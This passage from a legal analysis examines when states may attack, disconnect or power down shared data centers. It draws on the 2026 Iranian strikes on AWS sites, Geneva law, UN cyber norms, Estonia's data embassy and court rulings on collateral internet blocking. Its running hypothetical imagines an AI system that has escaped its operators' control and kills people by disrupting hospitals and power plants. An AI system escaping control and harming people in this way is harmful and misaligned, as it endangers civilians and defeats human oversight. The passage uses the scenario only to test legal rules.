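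The damage lasted far longer than any of the accidental outages described earlier. In April, AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. In a statement quoted by Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, AWS said most customers had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

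Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, and Iranian state television said the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. The Intercept reported that on March 11 a news agency close to the government listed dozens of sites in the region, some owned by Microsoft and Google, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". In July, Iranian state media said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site in response to a US attack on a nuclear plant under construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. Bahrain said it had intercepted the attack, and AWS had not confirmed any damage when International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026) appeared.

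Nobody has shown publicly that any armed force used the Gulf data centers, and the evidence of military use is only circumstantial. Amazon is one of four companies that supply the Pentagon's warfighting cloud, and US forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, which relies heavily on Amazon's cloud, during the war. But US rules generally require cloud contractors to keep government data in the United States or on military premises. Klonowska and Schmitt think that any military use of the Gulf sites was more likely to involve running AI than storing data, because fast-moving operations need computers close by.

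### What makes a data center a military objective

Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, every object is civilian unless it is a military objective. Article 52(2) defines a military objective as an object whose nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action" and whose destruction or disabling offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the treaty, but the definition binds them as customary law.

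A data center's present or planned use usually decides the first condition. The building itself has to serve the military, so Amazon's contract with the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a target. According to the Just Security analysis, a site that processes intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI makes an effective contribution, but one that only stores the personnel records of civilian park rangers does not. Lawyers disagree about how close the link has to be. Under the US Defense Department's manual, the contribution need not be direct or proximate, while an International Law Association study group requires a proximate connection with the fighting.

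A data center's past use does not make it a military target. Anthropic built Claude partly on chips at an Amazon site in Indiana, and reporters for The Intercept asked whether that site was now the equivalent of a bomb factory. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international law scholar, replied that the site could be a target if it were currently training a model for military operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects.

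The second condition rules out attacks that offer only a vague or potential benefit. Even if an army keeps copies of its data at several sites, an attack on one site can still offer a definite advantage. UNIDIR likewise treats backup copies as irrelevant to this condition. But backups make the advantage smaller, which reduces the civilian harm that could be acceptable.

An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target beforehand, and on the prevailing view it must treat the object as civilian if doubt remains. The attacker need not be absolutely certain. Klonowska and Schmitt say the acceptable degree of doubt depends partly on the value of the target and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. Buzatu points out that cloud computing makes verification unusually difficult because providers move work between sites and outsiders cannot see what each one is processing.

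Iran's explanations weaken its case. A state cannot bomb a building to discover whether it is a military target. Retaliation for an attack on a nuclear plant does not justify the strikes either, because it has nothing to do with how anyone used the data center. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call the March strikes likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were unlawful if no armed force was using the sites or was almost certain to use them. Their more cautious conclusion fits the public evidence better, because Iran may have had unpublished intelligence. But Iran needed that intelligence before it attacked, and its statement about identifying the sites' role suggests that it did not have it.

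### A dangerous AI system that no military uses

Suppose that no armed force uses the AI system in H or anything else at the site. The system has killed ten people in V, but an object is a military objective only if it contributes to military action, so being dangerous is not enough. V and H were not at war before V's strike, so the site had no military action to support. On an ordinary reading of Article 52(2), V would be starting a conflict by attacking a civilian object. The strike would be unlawful however many lives were at stake, and the question of whether the harm was excessive would not arise.

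V could answer that if the AI system's operations against its hospitals and power plants amount to an armed attack, they must also be military action, and the machines running the system contribute to it directly. Otherwise, V might have a right to use force in self-defense but no lawful target. That result would be uncomfortable, but V's reading would stretch the definition of a military objective. A state could use the same argument to bomb any foreign factory or dam that was accidentally killing its people.

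The US view that a military objective may include property that sustains an enemy's war effort would not help V either, because an AI system that nobody directs sustains no state's war effort. That view matters in the Iran war, where a targeting guide from Just Security discusses whether states may attack tankers carrying export oil as "war-sustaining" objects. V's position would change if H's armed forces began to use the system, or if V could stop it without an "attack" in the legal sense.

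### Whether switching off machines is an attack

The ban on targeting civilian objects and the limit on excessive harm apply to attacks, which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* defines a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. It records disagreement among its experts about operations that stop machines from working without physical harm. *Wired Warfare 3.0* (Schmitt, 2019) describes three positions, which lead to different results for a server that V has disabled.

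| What the server needs afterwards | Damage only if parts need repair or replacement | Damage also if software or essential data needs reinstalling | Any loss of function is damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New parts | Damage | Damage | Damage |
| A new copy of its operating system | No damage | Damage | Damage |
| Only a restart | No damage | No damage | Damage |

The ICRC is close to the broadest position. It regards any operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack, whether the attacker uses a bomb or software, but it accepts that jamming radio signals has not traditionally been considered an attack.

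V's power cut would count as an attack under all three positions, because V expects it to kill 60 people. The deaths count even though V is not aiming at the patients. If V's technicians instead broke into the control plane and stopped the 500 servers, and the servers needed only a restart afterwards, the operation would count as an attack only under the broadest position. V could therefore argue that the ban on attacking civilian objects does not apply to its narrow measure, although it would still need an excuse for breaching H's sovereignty.

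Lawyers have not settled whether loss of function also counts as collateral harm when nothing is damaged and nobody is hurt, but they agree that inconvenience does not. According to Just Security, an attacker could ignore the trouble people in Dubai had accessing their bank accounts unless it led to physical consequences such as severe hunger. The loss of critical medical services would count if it affected people's health. So V would have to count the patients who died in third state T, but perhaps not a day of missed payments at T's bank.

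### Whether data is an object

Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts concluded that data is not an object. They relied on the ordinary meaning of the word and on a 1987 ICRC commentary that describes an object as something visible and tangible. On this view, an army that deletes a country's tax records without breaking any equipment or endangering anyone has not attacked a civilian object. A minority would protect data essential to civilians' well-being, and the ICRC has also expressed concern about leaving such data unprotected.

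Mačák (2015), in *Military Objectives 2.0*, argues that all data is an object because people can alter and destroy it. This would extend both what armies may attack and what they must spare. Weapons logs could become lawful targets, while a stock exchange's records would normally have the same protection as its building. The usual objection is that states have not yet adopted this rule in practice. Mačák replies that interpreting "object", a word already in a treaty, does not require new state practice.

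Schmitt, the manual's general editor, finds none of these positions satisfactory. The majority's view leaves vital records exposed. Mačák's view would restrict information operations that armies have long conducted, such as disrupting civilian media. He finds the minority's approach the most attractive, but it makes the meaning of "object" depend on how badly civilians would suffer from losing the data. Schmitt therefore proposes that states refrain, as a matter of policy, from cyber operations that interfere with essential civilian functions, whatever they think the law requires.

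Bombs destroy data and disks together, but the two may differ greatly in value. If V destroyed the only copy of third state G's registry, the majority's approach would count the ruined disks and any physical harm that followed, while Mačák's would also count the registry itself. The same question arises over the data that AWS customers permanently lost in the Gulf.

### Two views of a shared site

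Suppose that V and H are already at war and that H's army uses the AI system to plan its operations. The 500 servers are then a military objective in a building full of civilian machines. Lawyers often call such a building a dual-use object, although Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) notes that the law of armed conflict has no such category. Under the prevailing view, military use of part of an object makes the whole object a military objective.

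The remaining dispute is about the civilian parts. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible military objective as part of that harm. The ICRC does, and many lawyers agree. The ICRC would also require the attacker to take feasible steps to spare those parts.

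Suppose the site contains 9,500 servers belonging to other tenants. V plans to bomb it when the building is empty, and the hospitals have switched to working standby systems, so V expects no deaths. H's army has a copy of the AI system elsewhere and would need only an hour to start using it.

On the US and Israeli view, the strike would probably be lawful, because V would gain a small advantage and the loss of the 9,500 servers, the only harm, would not count in the proportionality assessment. On the ICRC's view, the loss would count, and destroying 9,500 civilian servers to delay H's army by an hour would probably be excessive. If the AI system were winning the war for H and had no backup, even the loss of every server might not be excessive, so the strike might be lawful on both views.

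Both views count damage to other buildings and harm to people, including deaths caused by the loss of a medical service. The choice between them therefore matters most when a strike would destroy equipment without killing anyone. Choosing one over the other would do little to help V justify 60 deaths.

V might also have trouble relying on the first view, because it applies most clearly to objects that an attacker cannot hit in part. A bomb may be unable to hit only 500 servers, especially if it starts a fire, but someone with access to the control plane can target them alone. H could argue that V's choice of an imprecise weapon does not make a site indivisible. Moffet and Travers take a stricter position on shared sites, arguing that a physical strike risks being indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, unless the military servers are in separate premises.

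### Precautions by the attacker and the defender

An attacker must take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. It must call off an attack if it learns that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that instead of destroying a data center, the attacker could use a cyber operation to cut the army's access to its data, or strike only the part of the building that contains the military servers. On the US and Israeli view, V would have to consider these alternatives to protect people and neighboring buildings, but not to protect other tenants' machines.

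The defending state has a duty too, and in practice it has to act well before any attack. It must do what is feasible to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks, which for computing means separating military systems from civilian ones or shielding the civilian ones in some other way. The Just Security analysis describes three ways to do this:

- The armed forces can stay out of data centers that serve civilians. South Korea built a separate defense data center, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services.
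- If they need a commercial provider, they can keep classified data in separate buildings or in self-contained modules, which Amazon supplies to the Pentagon.
- If they have to share a site, they can choose one that holds no critical civilian data, such as health or banking records.

Armed forces have reasons to resist separating military from civilian computing. Israel argues that commercial clouds give its forces computing power and storage that state-owned data centers cannot match. US practice varies. According to The Intercept, Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, while Google says the Pentagon uses both its ordinary public cloud and isolated networks.

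Moffet and Travers think the law already requires physical separation of military and civilian systems, and compare a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR treats this as an open question, and also asks whether the host state, the provider or the state that benefits from the data center should protect it. The word "feasible" leaves room for military needs, so the law is unlikely to require separate buildings in every case. But a state that can afford separate buildings would find it hard to justify putting its targeting software next to hospital records to save money.

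In the example, H would breach this duty if its army rented machines beside the hospitals' machines when it could reasonably have rented them elsewhere. The duty does not require H to move a civilian developer's AI system away from the hospitals' machines, however dangerous the system is. H's breach would not release V from its own obligations, because the patients did not choose where H's army put its software.

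### V's power cut during a war

If H's army uses the AI system, V has a lawful target but still has to justify 60 expected deaths. The law sets no fixed limit on the deaths an attack may cause, so V would have to compare the 60 deaths with the military advantage it expects, which means hindering H's operations or helping V's own. If H's army depends on the system to direct a missile campaign and has no substitute, 60 deaths might not be excessive. If the army could switch to another copy within an hour, they would almost certainly be excessive.

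V could not count every life it hoped to save as part of its military advantage. Lives saved by stopping H's missiles would count, because saving them is part of the benefit of hindering H's operations. But suppose the AI system has also escaped H's control and is disrupting V's hospitals on its own. Ending that disruption would save lives without necessarily giving V a military advantage. A judge applying the rule strictly might give those lives no weight, even though they would count in V's favor under the law of self-defense.

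In this case, it is particularly hard for V to justify cutting the power instead of cutting connectivity. H's commanders are outside the building, so they could not use the AI system once the site was disconnected, even if it kept running. V would need to show either that something inside the building would remain useful to H's army, or that stopping the machines themselves, with a slightly better chance of success, justified 40 more expected deaths.

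An attacker has to consider only the harm it could reasonably foresee. Klonowska and Schmitt acknowledge that the indirect effects of striking a data center can be hard to predict, but V has already estimated the deaths. It would have to count patients in T as well as in H, because the rule protects civilians whatever their nationality.

H may be neutral in the war. UNIDIR warns that an army's cloud computing may run in neutral countries, and that attacks on it could spread the conflict. If V's enemy were another state that rented the 500 servers in H, V would be attacking a target in a neutral country and could end up at war with H as well.

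## Special protection for hospitals, critical infrastructure and foreign government data

Armies at war must respect and protect hospitals, but no comparable treaty protects hospitals that lose their records when V, the acting state, disconnects a data center in peacetime. Governments have instead agreed on voluntary norms for how they use computers against one another. Foreign government data has older and firmer protection, which states developed for embassies and paper files. Governments made both sets of rules with an opponent in mind who wants to damage, seize or read something. V wants to do none of this to the other tenants, so the rules fit its case badly.

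### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

In 2015, a UN group of government experts recommended 11 voluntary, non-binding norms of responsible state behavior in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. A later UN group's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) added guidance on each norm. That group included experts from 25 countries, among them the United States, Russia and China.

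Norm (f) is the most relevant to the hospitals. Under it, states should not carry out or knowingly support a cyber operation that breaches international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its service to the public. The experts' examples of critical infrastructure include health care, energy, water, financial services and telecommunications. Each state decides which infrastructure is critical within its own jurisdiction, so third state T can designate its hospitals, but probably not the servers in host state H that they depend on. That limit may not matter, because V would be impairing the hospitals' service in T wherever the servers were.

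Norm (f) gives T no new right, because it covers only activity that already breaches international law. The experts confirmed that norms do not limit otherwise lawful action. The norm therefore does not restrict V if V has a valid claim of self-defense against T, and if V has no legal ground, T can already complain of the underlying breach. The norm also covers only the use of information and communications technology, so it would apply if V hacked the site's power controls but not if V bombed the substation.

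The guidance may be more useful inside V's own government. The experts encouraged states to adopt laws and policies requiring "comprehensive review and oversight" of their cyber operations if those operations may affect another state's essential services. In V, that could mean having someone outside the team planning the shutdown check the team's estimate of 20 or 60 deaths.

Other norms help V. Under norm (h), H should respond to appropriate requests to mitigate malicious cyber activity from its territory aimed at V's critical infrastructure. Under norm (c), states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. The experts expect a state in H's position to take reasonable steps that are "proportionate, appropriate and effective", and suggest that it seek help from other states or companies if it lacks the means. H could cite the word "proportionate"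 to refuse to disconnect the whole site if the provider could stop only the AI system's 500 servers. H could also object that an AI system commits no internationally wrongful act if no state directs it. V would then have to rely on norm (h) and argue that software can be malicious.

### Whether foreseen damage is intentional

The experts did not define "intentionally" in their guidance on norm (f). V would say that it means "on purpose". V wants to stop 500 servers and would prefer that every hospital kept working. If "intentionally" covered all foreseeable effects, it would exclude very little, because almost any operation against a shared system has some foreseeable effect on other users. UN documents also refer repeatedly to "malicious" activity, which describes a ransomware gang better than a government trying to stop a dangerous AI system.

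T would answer that a state intends whatever it knows will follow from its acts. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, offers some support, because it treats a person as intending a consequence if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. V might reply that the deaths are uncertain, but norm (f) concerns infrastructure, and V knows for certain that disconnecting the site will cut off every tenant.

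T can also argue from the norm's grammar. "Intentionally" comes before "damages" and is not repeated before "otherwise impairs". If it applies only to "damages", a state can breach the norm by impairing a hospital's service without intending to. V could reply that "otherwise" links the two verbs, so "intentionally" applies to both.

| What V does | "Intentionally" means on purpose | It includes what V knows will happen | Impairment needs no intent |
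|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the 500 servers, unaware that a hospital in T uses a product running on them | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Disconnects the site, knowing that hospitals will lose service | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Disconnects the site to put pressure on T | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The table applies only if V's act breaches international law in some other way, since the norm would not apply otherwise. The middle reading seems best. The experts asked states to review operations that "may impact" another country's essential services, which would make little sense if only deliberate harm mattered. But under the last reading, V would violate the norm by causing an accident it could not have foreseen, and governments would be unlikely to accept that for their own operations.

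### What the 2025 report and its successor added

A working group open to all UN members discussed the norms from 2021 to 2025. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirms the 11 norms and adds none. In it, governments also listed data centers and cloud computing services among the systems increasingly vulnerable to malicious activity, and underlined the need to protect critical infrastructure that serves several countries.

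The group also set up a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, which opened in May 2024. The UN secretariat tests it every six months, and governments practiced using it in March 2025. V could use the directory to reach officials in T and in third state G before disconnecting the site, although the official who answers may not know which hospitals rent machines in H. Schaller wanted a code of conduct on the plea of necessity to provide for this kind of contact, among other things.

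Governments spent much of the four years arguing over whether to carry out the existing norms or write new ones. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, counts more than 800 statements on the subject over 11 sessions. Russia, Iran, Pakistan and others wanted a binding treaty. Several Western governments strongly opposed one, arguing that the real problem was states ignoring the rules they already had.

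A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has taken over the work. It held its first substantive session in July 2026 and scheduled its two specialist groups to meet for the first time on December 7 to 11. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* says the body has inherited the old disagreement and a consensus rule that gives every state a veto. The article expects shared understandings of how existing norms apply to attacks on critical infrastructure, rather than new norms. Such an understanding could settle the meaning of "intentionally", but the people who know most about shared infrastructure may not take part in the talks. Governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organizations that applied to join, many of them network operators and researchers.

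### Health care as a special case

Lawyers have argued for stronger legal protection of hospitals than governments have. In 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 100 of them signed *The Oxford Statement on the International Law Protections Against Cyber Operations*, published by the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict. Under point 2, international law prohibits state cyber operations that have "serious adverse consequences for essential medical services in other States". The prohibition depends on an operation's effects, whatever the state intended.

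The difference matters for attacks like WannaCry, which led to the cancellation of more than 19,000 appointments and procedures in England's National Health Service in 2017. *The International Law Protections against Cyber Operations Targeting the Healthcare Sector* (Urs, Dias and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack as indiscriminate. If a state launched such a program without caring where it spread, the Oxford test would cover the harm to patients, but norm (f) might not if "intentionally" covers only damage done on purpose.

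V would fail the Oxford test if it cut the site's connectivity or power by hacking, because it expects patients to die as a result. It would probably pass if it stopped only the 500 servers. Point 4 would help V against H, because a state must take all feasible measures to stop a cyber operation from its territory that will harm health care facilities abroad, if it knows or should know about the operation. Unlike norm (c), this duty does not depend on finding an internationally wrongful act.

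The statement is not law, however, and its signatories did not explain which binding rule supports point 2. One candidate is the rule against intervention. Suella Braverman, then Britain's attorney general, said in a 2022 speech that a covert foreign cyber operation would be unlawful intervention if it coercively prevented the supply of essential medical services. *Cross-Border Cyber Operations Targeting Healthcare as Unlawful Intervention* (Urs, 2024) examines the same rule. But intervention normally requires coercion, and V is not trying to make T do anything. T would have a better case under the rule on sovereignty, because many governments regard physical harm on a state's territory as a violation even without coercion. Britain could not easily make that argument, because it has denied that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace.

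Other governments have supported protecting hospitals in more general terms. Kastelic reports that Switzerland, Israel, Bangladesh, Ireland and Sierra Leone were among those that stressed in the UN working group that the health sector is critical. These statements do not establish whether V may disconnect a hospital abroad to save patients at home.

At the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent in October 2024, governments and Red Cross and Red Crescent organizations adopted a resolution on digital harm in war, *Protecting civilians and other protected persons and objects* (2024). They expressed concern about operations "directed against, or incidentally affecting" civilian systems, including across borders. They also called on warring parties to protect civilian infrastructure that serves several countries, in line with their existing obligations.

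The rules the resolution recalls apply only in armed conflict, so it would help T's hospitals only if V's measure formed part of one. For peacetime, its preamble merely acknowledges that hospitals and critical infrastructure are at risk "at all times" and calls on states to protect them within the applicable law. In *The ICT resolution of the 34th International Conference*, Tilman Rodenhauser, a legal adviser at the ICRC, calls the resolution "only the first step".

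### Diplomatic archives and state immunity

G's registry might seem better protected than a hospital's records because it belongs to a government. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, an embassy's archives and documents are inviolable at all times and wherever they are. The host country may not search or seize them, and must let the embassy communicate freely for official purposes. If G's embassy in H kept its files on a rented server, there would be a good argument that they were still part of its archives.

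A ministry in G runs the national registry for G's own citizens, so the registry is not part of an embassy's archives merely because a copy is abroad. The Convention's duties also fall mainly on the state that hosts the embassy. V has not agreed to host G's embassy in H, so making V responsible for that embassy's internet connection would stretch the Convention.

State immunity covers a wider range of property. As a rule, one country's courts may not seize or freeze another state's property if it serves a governmental, non-commercial purpose. A 2004 UN convention calls such steps measures of constraint and gives extra protection to state archives. An official registry would probably qualify, even on a commercial provider's disks. But the convention deals with measures connected with court proceedings, and V's technicians would not be enforcing a court order. Some lawyers argue that immunity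 also protects state property from seizure by a government acting without a court, but V would not be seizing anything.

The argument could arise if H acted through its own courts, for example if a judge ordered the electricity company to cut the site's power. G could claim immunity for its registry, and H would answer that the order concerned the building's electricity supply, not G's property. H's answer is stronger because G owns neither the building nor the cables.

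### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia decided not to rely on these general rules. It wanted copies of essential state data outside its borders so that the government could keep working during a large cyberattack or an invasion, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*. GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg* reported plans to store ten priority databases in Luxembourg, including the treasury's information system and the registers of pensions, businesses and identity documents.

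The two countries signed a treaty in June 2017. Its text appears in the Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017), along with the Luxembourg government's commentary. Despite the nickname, the commentary explains that the data center is not an embassy in law and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. The treaty's preamble describes the Convention as insufficient for hosting data, so the two governments wrote similar protections of their own:

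- Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's approval, and the premises are exempt from search, requisition, attachment (seizure by court order) and execution.
- Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process.
- All the data counts as Estonia's archives and is inviolable, with the same exemptions as the premises.
- Luxembourg must protect the premises against intrusion and damage as well as it protects its own.
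- Nobody may censor the data center's communications or subject them to a "restriction of any kind".
- If events beyond both parties' control interrupt communications, the data center gets the same priority as a diplomatic mission.

The treaty presumes Estonia's approval to enter the room housing its machines if a fire or other emergency endangers safety and requires immediate protective measures. Luxembourg might rely on this provision to let technicians in if a dangerous AI system had reached those machines. But presumed approval to enter does not allow the technicians to disconnect the machines, and the treaty has no emergency exception to its ban on restricting communications.

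Ordinary cloud customers have none of this protection. Patrick Houtsch, who directed Luxembourg's government computing center, told Euronews (2019) that Estonia could have used a public cloud but "would not have the same guarantees". G's registry is in the position Estonia avoided, because G rents machines under a commercial contract and has no promises from H.

### Ukraine's emergency move and the Gulf proposals

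Ukraine did not have time to follow Estonia's approach. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, it changed its law so that government bodies could keep data in commercial clouds, and then copied important state registers to data centers elsewhere in Europe. The main protection was practical, because a missile that hit a government server room in Kyiv could no longer destroy the only copy. Spreading data across several sites also protects it from V's power cut, unlike a treaty with one host.

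Governments in the Gulf see data embassies as a way to attract foreign customers. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's technology regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign governments keep data in the kingdom under their own legal systems. But if a foreign government had kept a data embassy in one of the Amazon buildings that Iranian drones hit in March 2026, the host's promise of inviolability would not have bound Iran. The host might still have had a duty to take appropriate measures to protect the data embassy from damage, but that duty would not have amounted to a guarantee against drone strikes.

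### When the registry is only unreachable

Suppose V disconnects the site in H for six hours. During that time, G's officials cannot issue birth certificates or check who owns a house, although the disks keep running and nobody opens, copies or deletes G's registry. The table shows what G could argue under each form of protection.

| Protection | Who has to respect it | If someone seizes or reads the data | If the data is only unreachable |
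|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic archives | Mainly the country that hosts the embassy | Forbidden, but a national registry probably does not qualify | Unclear, and of little use against V |
| State immunity | Mainly courts | A court may not order seizure | Little help, even if a court ordered the shutdown |
| A treaty like Estonia's | The host state | Forbidden | The host may not restrict communications, but V is not bound |
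| An ordinary cloud contract | The provider | Depends on the contract and H's law | At most, a claim against the provider |

G could argue that inviolability should also cover loss of access. A state keeps archives in order to use them, and an official who locks a paper archive for six hours has interfered with it even if no file is moved. This is a reasonable view of what inviolability is for, especially for a data embassy, which exists to keep a government working.

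The Estonian treaty partly supports this argument and partly undermines it. Its ban on restricting communications would cover the disconnection if Luxembourg ordered it. But that ban is separate from the clause on inviolable archives, which refers to search, requisition, attachment and execution. If "inviolable" already covered loss of access, the separate ban would have been largely unnecessary. G, which has no treaty, would therefore have trouble arguing that inviolability under general law covers loss of access.

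The length of the outage should also matter. Six hours offline would be a minor inconvenience for most registries. If V kept the site offline for months and G had no copy, the effect on G would be close to that of a seizure, and V could hardly defend itself by saying that the files were intact but inaccessible. Destroying the data would be worse still. ComplexDiscovery's *When hacktivists join the fight* considers a wartime scenario in which hackers erase a country's birth records and their backups, and concludes that this is a prohibited attack on a civilian object under the interpretation that most published government positions support. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts took the opposite view of data, so governments appear to be moving away from the experts' position, but only on erasure.

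G's best argument against V is probably still that V violated G's sovereignty by interfering with a governmental function. Some governments would reject this argument because the machines are in H.

A treaty between G and H would matter most to G if H agreed to the shutdown. H's consent would settle V's dispute with H, but H cannot waive G's rights. If H had promised G what Luxembourg promised Estonia, H would breach that promise by letting V disconnect the site, and would need its own excuse, such as necessity. H could not claim that the interruption was beyond its control, because it had approved it. H would therefore have a strong reason to insist that V stop only the 500 servers, or at least give G time to copy the registry first.

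## Human rights rulings on blocked hosting and internet shutdowns

People who lose a service may have a complaint under human rights law even if host state H consents to acting state V's shutdown or orders one itself, because that law protects individuals, including against their own government. The closest rulings concern governments that blocked lawful websites while trying to block a banned one, or cut off the internet during protests. Several of these governments lost because no adequate law allowed what they did.

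### The test courts use

Freedom of expression covers the channels people use as well as what they say, so blocking a website or a network interferes with it. A government may interfere only if it has a legal basis clear enough for people to foresee its effects and for judges to control officials. The interference must pursue a legitimate aim, such as public safety or health. It must also be necessary and proportionate, so it may go no further than the aim requires.

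The European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both use versions of this test. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in 2011 that restrictions on websites should generally target specific content, and that generic bans on certain sites are incompatible with the Covenant.

Under the first condition of the human rights test, a shutdown that saves many lives can still be a violation if no law allowed it. Under the rules on self-defense or the plea of necessity, it hardly matters whether V's or H's own parliament authorized the measure.

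### Two cases of collateral blocking

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) concerned Google Sites, a service for building websites. In June 2009, a Turkish court ordered a block on one site whose owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The telecommunications authority said it could block that site only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the next day the court allowed it to do so. Ahmet Yıldırım, who published academic work on Google Sites and had no connection with the accused, could no longer open his own website. He asked the Turkish court to block only the offending site's address, but it relied on the authority's opinion that only a full block would work.

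The European Court found a violation of freedom of expression. Turkish law let judges block publications suspected of certain crimes, but nobody suspected Yıldırım's site or Google Sites as a whole. The law also did not require judges to look for a narrower measure or to weigh the harm to other users. The European Court said the judges should have considered that the block made large quantities of information inaccessible and had "a significant collateral effect". Nothing in the file showed that anyone had first told Google about the illegal page.

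*Case of Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020) is closer to the situation in a shared data center. Kharitonov ran a news site about electronic publishing. His American host, DreamHost, kept it on a server where many websites shared one IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. In December 2012, Russia's drug control agency decided to block a collection of folk tales about cannabis, another site at that address. The telecoms regulator blacklisted the address, and Kharitonov's Russian readers lost access for about three months.

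Russia replied that it had warned DreamHost beforehand, and its Constitutional Court told Kharitonov to take the matter up with the host. The European Court disagreed, noting that Kharitonov controlled neither DreamHost nor the other site and had suffered because of "an incidental connection, at the infrastructure level". A hospital that rents machines in the same building as a dangerous AI system would have the same kind of connection to it.

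The European Court objected that Russian law did not require the regulator to:

- check whether other sites used the address, although a common online tool could have listed them
- assess the collateral effects before blocking
- obtain approval from a court or another independent body
- notify the owners of the other sites.

The European Court also found a breach of the right to an effective remedy, because Kharitonov never saw the blocking decision and the Russian judges did not consider whether it was necessary to block every site at the address. A Slovak research group told the Court that Russia had blocked about 6.5 million internet resources by June 2017, 97% of them only because they were connected with something else. In a related judgment the same day, the Court found a violation where the authorities had blocked a whole website because of a single page or file, according to Voorhoof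 (2020), in *ECtHR*.

The European Court decided both *Yıldırım* and *Kharitonov* on the first condition alone, so it did not rule on whether a broad block would have been proportionate under a well-drafted law. It did write in *Kharitonov* that any indiscriminate block that affects lawful sites is arbitrary, which would rule out every broad measure if taken literally. But the judges were considering illegal content, and Russia could have left a book of folk tales online for another week without endangering anyone. A court dealing with an AI system that was killing people could reasonably refuse to apply that statement so literally.

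Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque went further in a separate opinion in the Turkish case. He argued that a government can never justify cutting off whole populations or sections of the public from the internet, even for national security. That position would be hard to defend if a ten-minute shutdown could save thousands of lives.

### Shutdowns during unrest

Access Now, a digital rights organization, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before, according to Telecompaper's *Vodafone research examines growing trend of deliberate internet restrictions*. Governments usually justify shutdowns by citing public order, and courts have seldom rejected that aim in principle.

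Togo restricted internet access during protests in September 2017. Its government told the ECOWAS Court, which hears human rights cases from West African states, that it had feared a civil war. In *Amnesty International Togo v. The Togolese Republic* (2020), the court accepted that national security can justify a restriction. But it ruled against Togo without weighing the danger against the harm, because Togo had not identified any national law that allowed the shutdown. The court described internet access as a "derivative right", which states must protect because people need it to exercise freedom of expression.

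Citing a law is not enough to justify an internet shutdown. Olatayo's *A Review of L’Association des Utilisateurs des Technologies de l’Information* describes the same court's May 2025 ruling against Senegal, which had suspended mobile internet during unrest in 2023. Senegal relied on its communications code, but the judges found the code too general to authorize a blanket suspension. Senegal had also failed to show that it considered narrower measures, such as acting against particular accounts or restricting access only in the areas of unrest. The court also found a violation of the right to work, because one applicant, an IT consultant, could not do his job offline. The right-to-work finding could help a business that lost its servers in H and had no complaint about speech.

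In July 2026, Mozambique's Constitutional Council struck down 18 provisions of a government telecommunications regulation, as CIPESA's *Mozambique's Internet Shutdown Case* (2026) reports. The regulation let officials suspend services and use their own technology inside operators' networks without the operators' consent. H would need much the same power to stop the AI system's servers if the provider refused. The Council held that only parliament could create powers that restrict fundamental rights in this way.

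India's Supreme Court set out similar principles in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), after the government cut communications in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019. It held that officials may not suspend the internet indefinitely and that any suspension must be necessary and proportionate. But it did not order the government to restore the connection. *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases* (Mukhopadhyay and Gupta, 2020) criticizes the judgment for giving no immediate relief to 12.5 million people. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, reports that Indian authorities kept issuing vague shutdown orders after the ruling.

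### An emergency without a statute

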